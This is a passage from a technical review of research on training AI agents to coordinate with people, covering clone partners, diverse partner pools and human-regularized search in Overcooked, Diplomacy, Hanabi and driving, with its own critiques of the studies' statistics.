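Errors in a clone can do even more damage when an agent plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues tested planning programs on two layouts. A planner that assumed its partner would act optimally did badly with the proxy, partly because people move much more slowly than an optimal player. A planner given an exact model of the proxy performed well, but one that used the training clone to predict the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward.

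These loops resemble the clones' own tendency to repeat actions. To make planning manageable, the researchers made the planner and its partner deterministic, so each always chose the same action when it was in the same state. If the planner expects the partner to step aside but the partner waits, the state may not change. The planner then makes the same wrong prediction and move again. A partner that sometimes acted at random would eventually break the loop.

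The clones also never adapt to their partner. Suppose an agent always goes clockwise. A person may notice this after a few trips and start to leave that side free, but a clone without memory will be just as likely to block the tenth trip as the first. The agent gets no benefit in training from being predictable, so it can't learn to take advantage of the way people adapt.

A learner may lead the clone into unfamiliar states and learn a strategy that depends on mistakes the clone makes there but people wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the clone on them. This is similar to DAgger, except that the learner's actions, as well as the clone's own, lead to the unfamiliar states.

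### Tests with unusual situations

Average scores can hide failures in rare situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes tests for Overcooked in which the right response is obvious. In one, someone has left a finished soup on a counter and the agent should deliver it. In another, the partner insists on taking a particular path and the agent should get out of the way. In a third, the partner has stopped playing and the agent should notice and take over.

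The clones did badly on these tests. Averaged over four new layouts, the best clone for each passed 21% of the tests with unusual states, 45% of those with awkward partners, and 29% of those that required memory to recognise the kind of partner. A hand-written model of a person, which chose a task and planned how to do it, passed 81%, 74% and 53%. But their average game scores were fairly close, at 71.8 for the clones and 77.7 for the hand-written model.

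None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved the test results and the average score. The 20 clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, because the researchers didn't have enough games to clone each person individually.

A better model of a person didn't reliably make a better training partner. Agents trained with the hand-written models generally did worse than those trained with clones, and adding more hand-written models often didn't help. Knott and colleagues suspect that the models were so varied that learning became too difficult. All the scores come from simulated partners, because real people's games varied too much to be informative without a very large sample.

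### When a poor clone is worse than none

The hand-made features matter a great deal when data is limited. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) instead trained clones on the full game state, using 40 simulated games, each in a different kitchen. In five test kitchens, pairs of these clones delivered no soups.

The clones still predicted held-out actions about as well as much more capable clones did. The players in the recordings waited about half the time, so a clone could score well by overestimating the probability of waiting. Pauses caused the same problem here as in the Minecraft and robot recordings, and the usual prediction test again failed to reveal it.

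Yang and colleagues then trained agents with these clones as partners. When paired with simulated humans, these agents did worse than self-play agents, because the clones rarely finished a job and the agents could learn little from them about sharing a kitchen.

To fix this, they started the clone from the weights of a self-play agent and then trained it on the human data. The clone could already make soup, so it could use the recordings to learn how people differ from an efficient player. Agents trained with these clones got the highest scores in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by a small margin.

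The simulated human in these experiments probably made this remedy look better than it would with real people. It planned its tasks sensibly and did nothing on half of its steps, so it behaved quite like a self-play agent with added pauses. That made a self-play agent a good starting point for cloning it. Real people also have less efficient habits, which may be harder to learn from a few recordings.

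### The same design in 2025

In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) again used clone partners, with one agent for all five layouts. When training the clones, they removed steps in which both players stayed still and gave more weight to rare actions. Both changes improved the clones' performance but made the training data less representative of how often people take each action.

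The HA² method divides the agent into two networks. A "manager" chooses a job, such as fetching an onion, and a "worker" carries it out. The worker earns its reward only for completing its job, so training does not encourage odd habits such as holding on to an onion until the partner stands in a particular place.

The table gives average scores for agents trained with a clone and with the population used in Fictitious Co-Play, which consists of self-play agents saved at different stages of training. The unfamiliar partners were a self-play agent, a human proxy and an agent that acted at random. In the altered kitchens, the researchers swapped two tiles and paired each agent with a copy of itself:

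| Training partner and design | Unfamiliar partners | Altered kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, ordinary agent | 102.5 | 10.6 |
| Clone, HA² | 151.6 | 111.9 |
| Population, ordinary agent | 133.0 | 8.7 |
| Population, HA² | 157.0 | 127.3 |

The ordinary agents' scores collapsed when only two tiles had moved, whichever partners they had trained with, so practising with a clone didn't teach them a general way to share a kitchen.

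HA² also improved scores with real people, in one study of 47 people for the clone-trained agents and another of 24 for the population-trained ones. People rated the clone-trained agents higher on every question, even though those agents generally scored lower. This may mean that an agent trained with human habits is more pleasant to play with, but different people rated the two kinds of agent, so the comparison is only suggestive.

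### Does a clone help only because it is more random?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the learner encounters a wider range of states. Perhaps any partner that had this effect would help as much, even if it didn't resemble a person.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. First, training in a population should also make an agent more robust, yet the population agent did no better with people. This is weak evidence, since the population had only three agents, which all trained together. Second, a planner can work out what to do in any state, yet it still did badly when it had the wrong expectations about its partner. This is a better argument, because knowing the proxy's policy improved the planner's score without changing the states it could handle. It shows that an accurate model of a partner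 can help, but not that the clone helped the learner for this reason.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested how much a wider range of states can do without any human data. They trained ten self-play agents separately and recorded games between them. Each agent then continued to train with itself, but started its games from states in those recordings. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. The table compares each agent's score with a copy of itself and its average score with the other agents:

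| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts greatly improved cooperation in the three layouts where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with each other, which supports the rival explanation. However, the partners were all AI agents, which may share habits that people don't have. In Cramped Room, the ordinary agents worked together almost perfectly, but Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did worse with people in that layout than the clone-trained agent did.

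Varied starts also helped much less in new kitchens where only one cook could see the recipe. In one of these, agents with varied starts averaged 156 when paired with themselves and −17 when paired with others. The agents had used private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, and a wider range of starting states didn't give those signals a shared meaning.

Knott and colleagues tried something similar with agents that already trained with clones. Starting from states in human games improved the agents' robustness test results but not their average score. A wider range of states may therefore add little to the average score once an agent trains with a clone, though it still helps in unusual situations.

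Carroll and colleagues had also proposed testing a single self-play agent trained on many layouts. Yang and colleagues' self-play agent had trained on about 1.5 million kitchens, which may help explain why it did better than agents trained with poor clones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, then tested the idea with real people. Their self-play agent trained on randomly generated kitchens and scored higher with people than agents trained with a population of partners in a single kitchen. So an agent can learn to cooperate fairly well with people in Overcooked without human recordings.

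Training in varied kitchens doesn't completely prevent private conventions, though. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game where two agents have to meet at the same goal. Agents trained in varied places did well in new places with a familiar partner but worse with a new one. The researchers then trained another agent with varied partners as well as varied places, and had it predict what would happen next. It scored about twice as much as the first agents when both the place and the partner were new. It also scored higher than the earlier method in a test where 73 people played Overcooked.

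E3T is the closest test of randomness itself. It trains the learner with a partner that mixes the learner's own policy with a random one (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026). For example, the partner might act at random three times in ten and otherwise do what the learner would do. Yan (2023) reports in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that E3T matched or beat training with populations in Overcooked. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T beat every other method except the paper's own. But E3T also trains the learner to predict its partner's actions, so these results may not be due to randomness alone.

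Randomness probably explains much of the clone's advantage in Overcooked, where many failures come from unfamiliar states. But randomness alone can't be enough, since Yang and colleagues' poor clones were unpredictable partners and made training worse. A more direct experiment would train one learner with a good clone and another with an equally competent and equally random partner without the clone's human preferences, then pair both learners with real people.

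## Training with a wider range of partners

Training with a single clone prepares an agent for one kind of partner. People differ in skill, in the way they walk round a counter and in the jobs they prefer, so an agent that works with strangers needs practice with many kinds of partner. Researchers therefore build a pool of simulated partners, draw one for each training game, and use reinforcement learning to raise the agent's average score across the pool. The partners' policies stay fixed, so the agent must adapt to them. It also needs a memory, because it can only find out what kind of partner it has by watching.

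The methods below differ mainly in where the partners come from. Researchers disagree about whether any of the partners need to come from recordings of people.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a pool without recording anyone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has three steps:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, each from different random starting weights.
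2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Agents that train separately can settle on different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise. Training also produces earlier versions of each agent, which stand in for less skilled players without any extra training.

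The FCP agent did much better when its training pool included these earlier versions. With a human proxy as partner, its team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the team made 8.6 deliveries when the pool included earlier versions and 1.0 when it didn't. Varying the partners' network designs gave no further benefit once the pool included earlier versions.

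Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games in the five Overcooked layouts. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups overall than teams with a self-play agent, a population agent or an agent trained with a clone (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the FCP agent to all three. In most layouts, the FCP agent spent more of the game moving than the other agents, probably because it got stuck less often. It also divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did.

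Strouse and colleagues thought that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of training partners, and that the agent might be a poor partner if people approach a task in ways that its reward doesn't reflect.

### Partners with their own preferences

An FCP partner may be unskilled, but it is always trained to increase the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem this causes in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup, but a mixture is worthless. Tomatoes take longer to fetch, so every partner in the FCP pool learned to make onion soup. When a human partner began a tomato soup, the FCP agent put onions in it.

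Their method, Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some partners a different reward from the game's. It is a weighted count of events:

hidden reward = w₁ × (number of times event 1 happens) + w₂ × (number of times event 2 happens) + …

The events include picking up an onion or delivering a soup. A partner with a large weight on putting tomatoes in pots, and none on onions, will probably cook tomato soup even though onion soup is quicker. The full method works like this:

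1. Draw the weights at random and train two agents together. One maximises the hidden reward, and its teammate maximises the game's ordinary score.
2. Repeat this with many sets of weights. Keep the hidden-reward partners that differ most in how often each event happens, since different weights often lead to the same behaviour.
3. Fill the other half of a 36-partner pool with agents from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP). These pursue the ordinary score but get a bonus for actions that the population rarely takes.
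4. Train the final agent with partners drawn from this pool.

Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any human policy that doesn't adapt to its partner. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal. The method's practical value depends on whether random weights on a hand-picked list of events produce the preferences people actually have.

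In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents from three other methods scored between 16 and 23.

Yu and colleagues also divided 60 people among five kitchens. The participants first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as high as possible. In free play, they clearly preferred HSP. When they played for points, all the methods did about equally well in the two simplest kitchens. HSP led in Counter Circuit and Many Orders, scoring 383 in the latter, where the others scored at most 324. In Distant Tomato, HSP was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes, but it had no advantage with people who preferred onions. Yu and colleagues also observed that in Coordination Ring, only HSP made way for a person trying to get past. The smaller differences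 in score are uncertain because each kitchen had only about 12 participants.

### Generating a new partner for every game

A pool of 36 or even 96 partners can't include every combination of habits. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a method called GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), which trains a model to generate partners, including ones that fall between those in its training data.

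The model is a variational autoencoder, with a latent variable z that represents a player's style, skill or intention. It learns from recorded games, which can come from people or from a simulated pool. For each simulated pool, Liang and colleagues paired the agents with one another and recorded 100,000 games. The encoder takes in up to 100 steps of a game and outputs a distribution over z, a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes in z and the player's game so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training maximises the average over the recorded games of

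[sum over t of log p(aₜ | z, game so far)] − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution, and the prior is the standard normal distribution, N(0, I). The first term is the ordinary behavioural cloning objective with z as an extra input, and the second is the usual penalty on q's divergence from the prior. (The paper prints a plus sign before β, which would reward the divergence.) Too strong a penalty could make the decoder ignore z, so Liang and colleagues raised β gradually and, with one exception, chose models whose divergence was about 32.

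They then trained the agent as follows:

1. At the start of each game, draw z from N(0, I).
2. Keep z fixed while the decoder chooses the partner's actions.
3. Use the team's score to improve the agent by reinforcement learning.

Because z stays the same throughout the game, the agent can benefit from recognising its partner's style early on.

Most generated partners may not resemble people, especially if the model learned from simulated agents. A few human recordings can correct this. Liang and colleagues ran the encoder on human games, averaged the resulting z values to get z̄, and drew new partners from N(z̄, I). They also trained the model further on the human games.

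Suppose z is a single number and people's games average 2. The shift then raises the share of generated partners with z above 1 from 16% to 84%. But the method uses only the average, so if half of all people were at −2 and half at 2, the average would be 0 and the shift would change nothing.

In the human study, 80 people played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and a new kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen offers both onion and tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives average scores for agents trained either directly with the partners from each source or with partners that GAMMA generated from that source. CoMeDi, one of the sources, trains partners to work badly with one another so that they form different conventions.

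| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy: direct | Multi-strategy: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human recordings, with the shift | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though the gain over MEP in Counter Circuit could easily be chance (p = 0.64). GAMMA couldn't add a strategy that its source partners lacked. The CoMeDi partners never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the partners GAMMA generated from them.

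The shifted version scored highest in both kitchens, but in Multi-strategy Counter its lead over the agent trained with a plain clone wasn't significant (p = 0.43). The paper's text gives improvements of 60% and 43% over the strongest earlier methods, but the scores in its table work out to improvements of about 20% and 9%.

### Searching for difficult partners

If GAMMA draws partners at random, the agent may spend much of its training with partners it can already handle. A second network, an *adversary*, could search for the difficult ones, but it might find partners that are difficult only because they do not cooperate.

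Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, deal with this in two ways. Their method, GOAT, searches only among partners that a frozen GAMMA-style model can produce, and it measures difficulty by *regret*:

1. Train the generative model on games between MEP agents, then freeze it.
2. Draw a random z and let the adversary turn it into a new value, z′.
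3. Have the partner with z′ play with a copy of itself and with the learning agent.
4. Subtract the second score from the first to get the regret.
5. Train the adversary to raise the regret and the agent to lower it.

If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent, the regret is 60, so the adversary has found a capable partner that the agent works badly with. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so its regret can't be above zero. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the team's score instead, it mostly chose poor partners, including one that stood in a corner.

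Selecting partners by regret also excludes some who are worth practising with. Someone who only fetches onions would score nothing when paired with a copy of themselves, since neither would serve the soup, but could be quite useful to an agent that served it. A beginner might well play like this.

In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher in Multi-strategy Counter than GAMMA with MEP partners. In Counter Circuit, it did about as well as GAMMA and plain MEP. The study didn't include the version of GAMMA that shifts towards human data. Its significance tests call for some caution, because one p-value is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing one game with each agent could hardly produce. The tests probably treated many measurements from the same game as independent. The GAMMA study, which reports p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹³ for 80 people, may have the same problem.

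CoMeDi and an earlier method, LIPO, aim to create a varied pool of partners with fewer resources. They train each partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the other partners. A partner can meet this goal by recognising its copy and sabotaging the others, which isn't a useful kind of variety.

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, discourage sabotage by starting some practice games between copies in situations that arose with other partners. A partner that ruins those situations also lowers its own score. In a simple meeting game, partners trained this way sabotaged about 1% of their games with others, compared with 9% for CoMeDi and 59% for LIPO. The full method, XPM-WM, also trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will continue, so that partners can practise with fewer real games.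 The number of game steps XPM-WM needs grows in proportion to the number of partners, whereas for CoMeDi and LIPO it grows faster.

Forty people then played 20 games each with agents trained on XPM-WM, LIPO and CoMeDi partners. The three agents scored about the same, so the main benefit of XPM-WM is that it needs fewer resources. Loo and colleagues also report that the XPM-WM agent's score depended least on its human partner's habits. Their figures support this for how often people plated soup and how much they moved, but not for how often they picked up onions. The XPM-WM agent's score differed by 2.6 dishes between people who picked up onions a lot and people who did so little, compared with 1.5 for LIPO and 1.3 for CoMeDi.

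### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

The self-play agent described earlier, which trained on randomly generated kitchens, used a method called Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). Jha and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two players must stand on different green squares. In a fixed grid, one pair of self-play agents might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the opposite, so agents from different pairs fail when they play together. If the squares move from game to game, a rule like "red goes up" stops working, and the agent has more reason to watch where its partner is going. The CEC agent scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 when it played with new partners on a grid it had not trained on.

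For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and they kept the five standard layouts out of training. They had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, the method that adds random actions to a self-play partner. E3T had the advantage of training in the test kitchens.

Jha and colleagues also tried varying partners and kitchens together, but without success. Zhang and colleagues got good results from this combination in 2026 with the agent described earlier, which also learned to predict what would happen next. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), follows FCP's approach, with six self-play agents and their earlier versions as partners. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the scores.

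The resulting agent adjusts to its partner's skill. At one point in Coordination Ring, with a well-trained partner, it usually puts its onion in the nearest pot, presumably leaving the partner to add the rest. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot and completes a soup there. CECP scored higher with people than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and CEC, but the study didn't include GAMMA, GOAT or an agent trained with a clone.

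Two other papers from 2026 build on the same ideas. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* still uses a pool of 16 partners, made up of self-play agents and their earlier versions. *Beyond Partner Diversity* moves from teams of two to teams of three and uses GAMMA as one of its baselines. Liang and colleagues expect the amount of data GAMMA needs to grow exponentially with the number of players, which would make larger teams difficult for it.

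### Are recordings of people necessary?

Strouse and colleagues concluded that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, and their FCP agent beat the agent trained with a clone. Liang and colleagues found the opposite order. Their clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as FCP in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as much in Multi-strategy Counter. The two studies differed in several ways:

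| | Strouse and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 114 | 80 |
| Kitchens | The five standard layouts | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter |
| Human games recorded in Counter Circuit | 5 | 15 |
| FCP pool | 96 partners from 32 agents | 24 partners from 8 agents |
| Better agent in Counter Circuit | FCP, or no clear difference | Clone-trained |

The complexity of the new kitchen, which Liang and colleagues emphasise, can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the studies also disagree about Counter Circuit. In each study, the losing method seems to have been at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen and split them between the training clone and the human proxy. Their clone-trained agent strongly preferred one pot, while Carroll and colleagues' original agent had used both. Liang and colleagues gave FCP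 a quarter as many partners as its inventors did.

FCP is also no longer the best method that uses no human data. In the GAMMA study, MEP scored 76 in Counter Circuit, while the clone-trained agent scored 54. In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone-trained agent beat agents trained directly with any of the three simulated pools. This is good evidence that even a few recordings can supply something these pools lack, perhaps because people use the tomatoes. But GAMMA with MEP partners did about as well in that kitchen without any recordings, and GOAT later beat a clone-trained agent in both kitchens. Human data therefore doesn't seem necessary for good results in Overcooked.

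Human data may still be a useful addition. The version of GAMMA with human data scored ten points more than the version with MEP partners alone in Counter Circuit, and five more in Multi-strategy Counter. The paper doesn't test whether these differences are significant, and it doesn't separate the effect of the shift from that of the further training.

A better experiment would give every method the same learning algorithm and computing time, then vary the number of human games and the size of the simulated pool separately. It should include GOAT, CECP, HSP and the shifted version of GAMMA, and test them with new people in kitchens such as Distant Tomato, where an efficient player has little reason to do what people commonly do. HSP is relevant because it was designed to supply such preferences without recordings. If a few dozen recordings still helped the best simulated pools in those kitchens,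 that would be strong evidence for collecting them.

### What people prefer in a partner

The score measures what the team achieved, so a person can raise it by working around a bad partner or doing most of the work alone. An agent can do the same, leaving the person with little to do. Most of these studies therefore also asked people what they thought of their partners, and their answers didn't always match the scores.

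The clearest example is CEC, which people rated higher on average than E3T despite its lower score. A version of CEC with some extra training in the test kitchen also scored below E3T, but its ratings were significantly higher (p < 0.01). People described CEC as the most adaptable and consistent partner and the least frustrating. It also collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the team makes fewer deliveries when the agent gets out of a person's way or goes along with their inefficient plan.

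Strouse and colleagues also found that people significantly preferred the clone-trained agent to the population agent, although the two delivered about the same number of soups. In Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA trained on human recordings scored slightly lower than the plain clone-trained agent but got more positive ratings. With CECP, however, the ratings matched the scores, as people rated the highest-scoring agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less of a hindrance than the others.

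Collisions are a useful measure because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* counted collisions per delivery in games with 40 people and found that its agent reduced them. However, an agent that stood in a corner would also avoid collisions, so the count should be reported with the score.

Which partner people prefer probably also depends on what they're trying to do. Yu and colleagues separated free play from playing for points for this reason. Most of the other ratings come from people recruited online, many of them new to Overcooked, who played short games and had little to lose if the team did badly. They might choose differently if they were paid per soup or had to work with the same partner for a week. A simple test would be to let people try each partner, then pick one for a longer, paid session.

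## Keeping a reinforcement learner close to human play

The agents in the last two sections encountered human habits only through their training partners, if at all. A clone can also influence the learner directly, if the learner is penalised for acting differently from it. The aim is a compromise between the clone, which acts like a person but may play badly, and a self-play agent, which plays well but may have habits that no person shares.

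### The formula

Let τ(a) be the clone's probability of taking action a in the current state, and Q(a) the total reward the learner can expect after taking it. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises

[sum over a of π(a) Q(a)] − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

The first term is the expected reward, and λ sets the price of differing from the clone. The best policy is

π(a) = τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives the formula.

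Suppose the clone takes its favourite action 80% of the time and another action 20% of the time, but the favourite is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. At λ = 1, the two weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54, so the favourite gets probability 0.8/1.34 = 0.60. Other values of λ give:

| λ | Clone's favourite | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
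| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so values of λ from different games aren't comparable.

### Chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tried this with Monte Carlo tree search in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. This standard method simulates possible continuations of a game, trying promising moves more often. If a clone supplies the starting probabilities, the search approximately solves a problem like the one above, but with π and τ swapped in the KL term.

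For chess they used the Maia clones described earlier, and for Go a clone of professional players. The table shows how often each clone's top choice matched the human move, alone and with 50 simulated continuations per move:

| Players | Clone alone | Clone with search, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
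| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

These gains are small, but the search also made the clones much stronger. With some settings, a clone with search won more than 90% of games against the clone alone and still predicted human moves better. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had previously found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but they used a standard chess program's settings, which tie the search less closely to the clone. Jacob and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when the search was tied too loosely to the clone, to 47.4% for the 1100-rated players.

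Search probably helps a clone predict players' moves because good players look ahead, which is hard for a clone to learn from single positions. It helped most when the clone was predicting players stronger than those it had learned from.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time and can support each other's units. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal an alliance through their moves.

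Jacob and colleagues built a search method for this game called piKL. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. Draw up to 30 likely actions for each player from the clone.
2. Simulate a choice by every player and estimate the value of the resulting position.
3. Update the average value of each action, then recalculate each player's policy with a version of the formula above.
4. Repeat many times and average the policies.

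At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, piKL predicted human orders better than search without a penalty. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for search without a penalty and 7.9% for the clone. Its lead over search without a penalty could be chance, since both scores have a standard error of 0.7 points.

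*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two agents, both called Diplodocus, trained by combining piKL with self-play. During the search, each player's λ comes from a range of values, and a higher λ makes a player act more like the clone. Diplodocus allows for players throughout this range but normally uses the lowest λ for its own moves, so it mostly pursues reward.

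They tested the agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14%:

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty, higher λ values | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a penalty, lower λ values included | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
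| BRBot | Reinforcement learning against clones | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA had been superhuman in a two-player version of the game, so its poor result here is good evidence that self-play alone doesn't prepare an agent for this mixture of cooperation and competition. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't establish a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But in a larger set of games among AI agents, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%.

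Those games also included an agent that began self-play from a clone but had no penalty afterwards. It scored only 15%. Its play became less human-like during training, so starting from a clone is not enough to keep an agent close to human play.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-High human-like but "boring". Another noticed that it often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined.

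### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is fully cooperative. The players try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, but each player can see only the other's hand and relies on a limited number of hints. A perfect game scores 25, and three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the penalty at several stages:

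1. They trained a clone on about 235,000 games from a board-game website.
2. They improved its play by search, with λ close to 1, 2, 5 or 10, and recorded 250,000 new games. A second clone learned from these games with the level of λ as an extra input.
3. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the second clone as its partner, and with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) for departing from the first clone.
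4. During play, another search corrected the agent's most serious mistakes but otherwise stayed close to its policy.

They compared this agent, called piKL3, with one that trained against the first clone without a penalty. In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed skill each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. In the second, a group of experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The table gives average scores:

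| People | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 people | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| The 14 experts among them | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Experts in repeated games | – | 21.2 | 22.2 |

In the first experiment, the two agents did about equally well overall. Both scored higher on average than the human experts did as partners, but with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, this could be chance. In the repeated games, 32% of games with piKL3 were perfect, compared with 23% for the other agent. The differences in perfect games (p = 0.058) and average score (p = 0.097) both favour piKL3, but neither is conclusive. Hu and colleagues didn't test the stages separately, so it's unclear which of them helped.

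The clone-trained agent scored 23.2 with its own clone, higher than it scored with the experts, even though the experts were much better players. It had probably learned to exploit the clone's habits that real people don't share. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) later used a similar penalty to refine clones that stand in for human players in Hanabi.

### Driving

Drivers also depend on conventions, such as how much space to leave and who goes first. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a behavioural clone on 30 minutes of human driving and used it to keep a self-play agent's driving close to human driving. The agent's only reward was +1 for reaching its destination.

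In 10,000 new traffic scenes, agents with and without the penalty reached their destinations about equally often when the same policy controlled every car. When the other cars instead replayed recordings of human drivers, the collision rate rose to 27.3% for the ordinary self-play agent but only to 14.7% for the agent with the penalty. The clone collided about as often (14.4%) as the agent with the penalty, but it reached its destination only 44% of the time, while that agent did so 76% of the time.

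Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with far more practice, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They also added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, and varied the amount of human data. The table gives results among recorded traffic. A collision counts as the agent's fault if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it:

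| Human driving | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination with no collision and without leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut the agent's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving (1.6%). But the agent left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. With ten minutes of data, its overall success rate fell.

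The collisions also became less severe, with the share above 15 miles an hour at impact falling from 23% to 2%. Slower driving may explain part of this, since agents with the penalty took an average of 64 steps to finish a run, compared with 38 without it.

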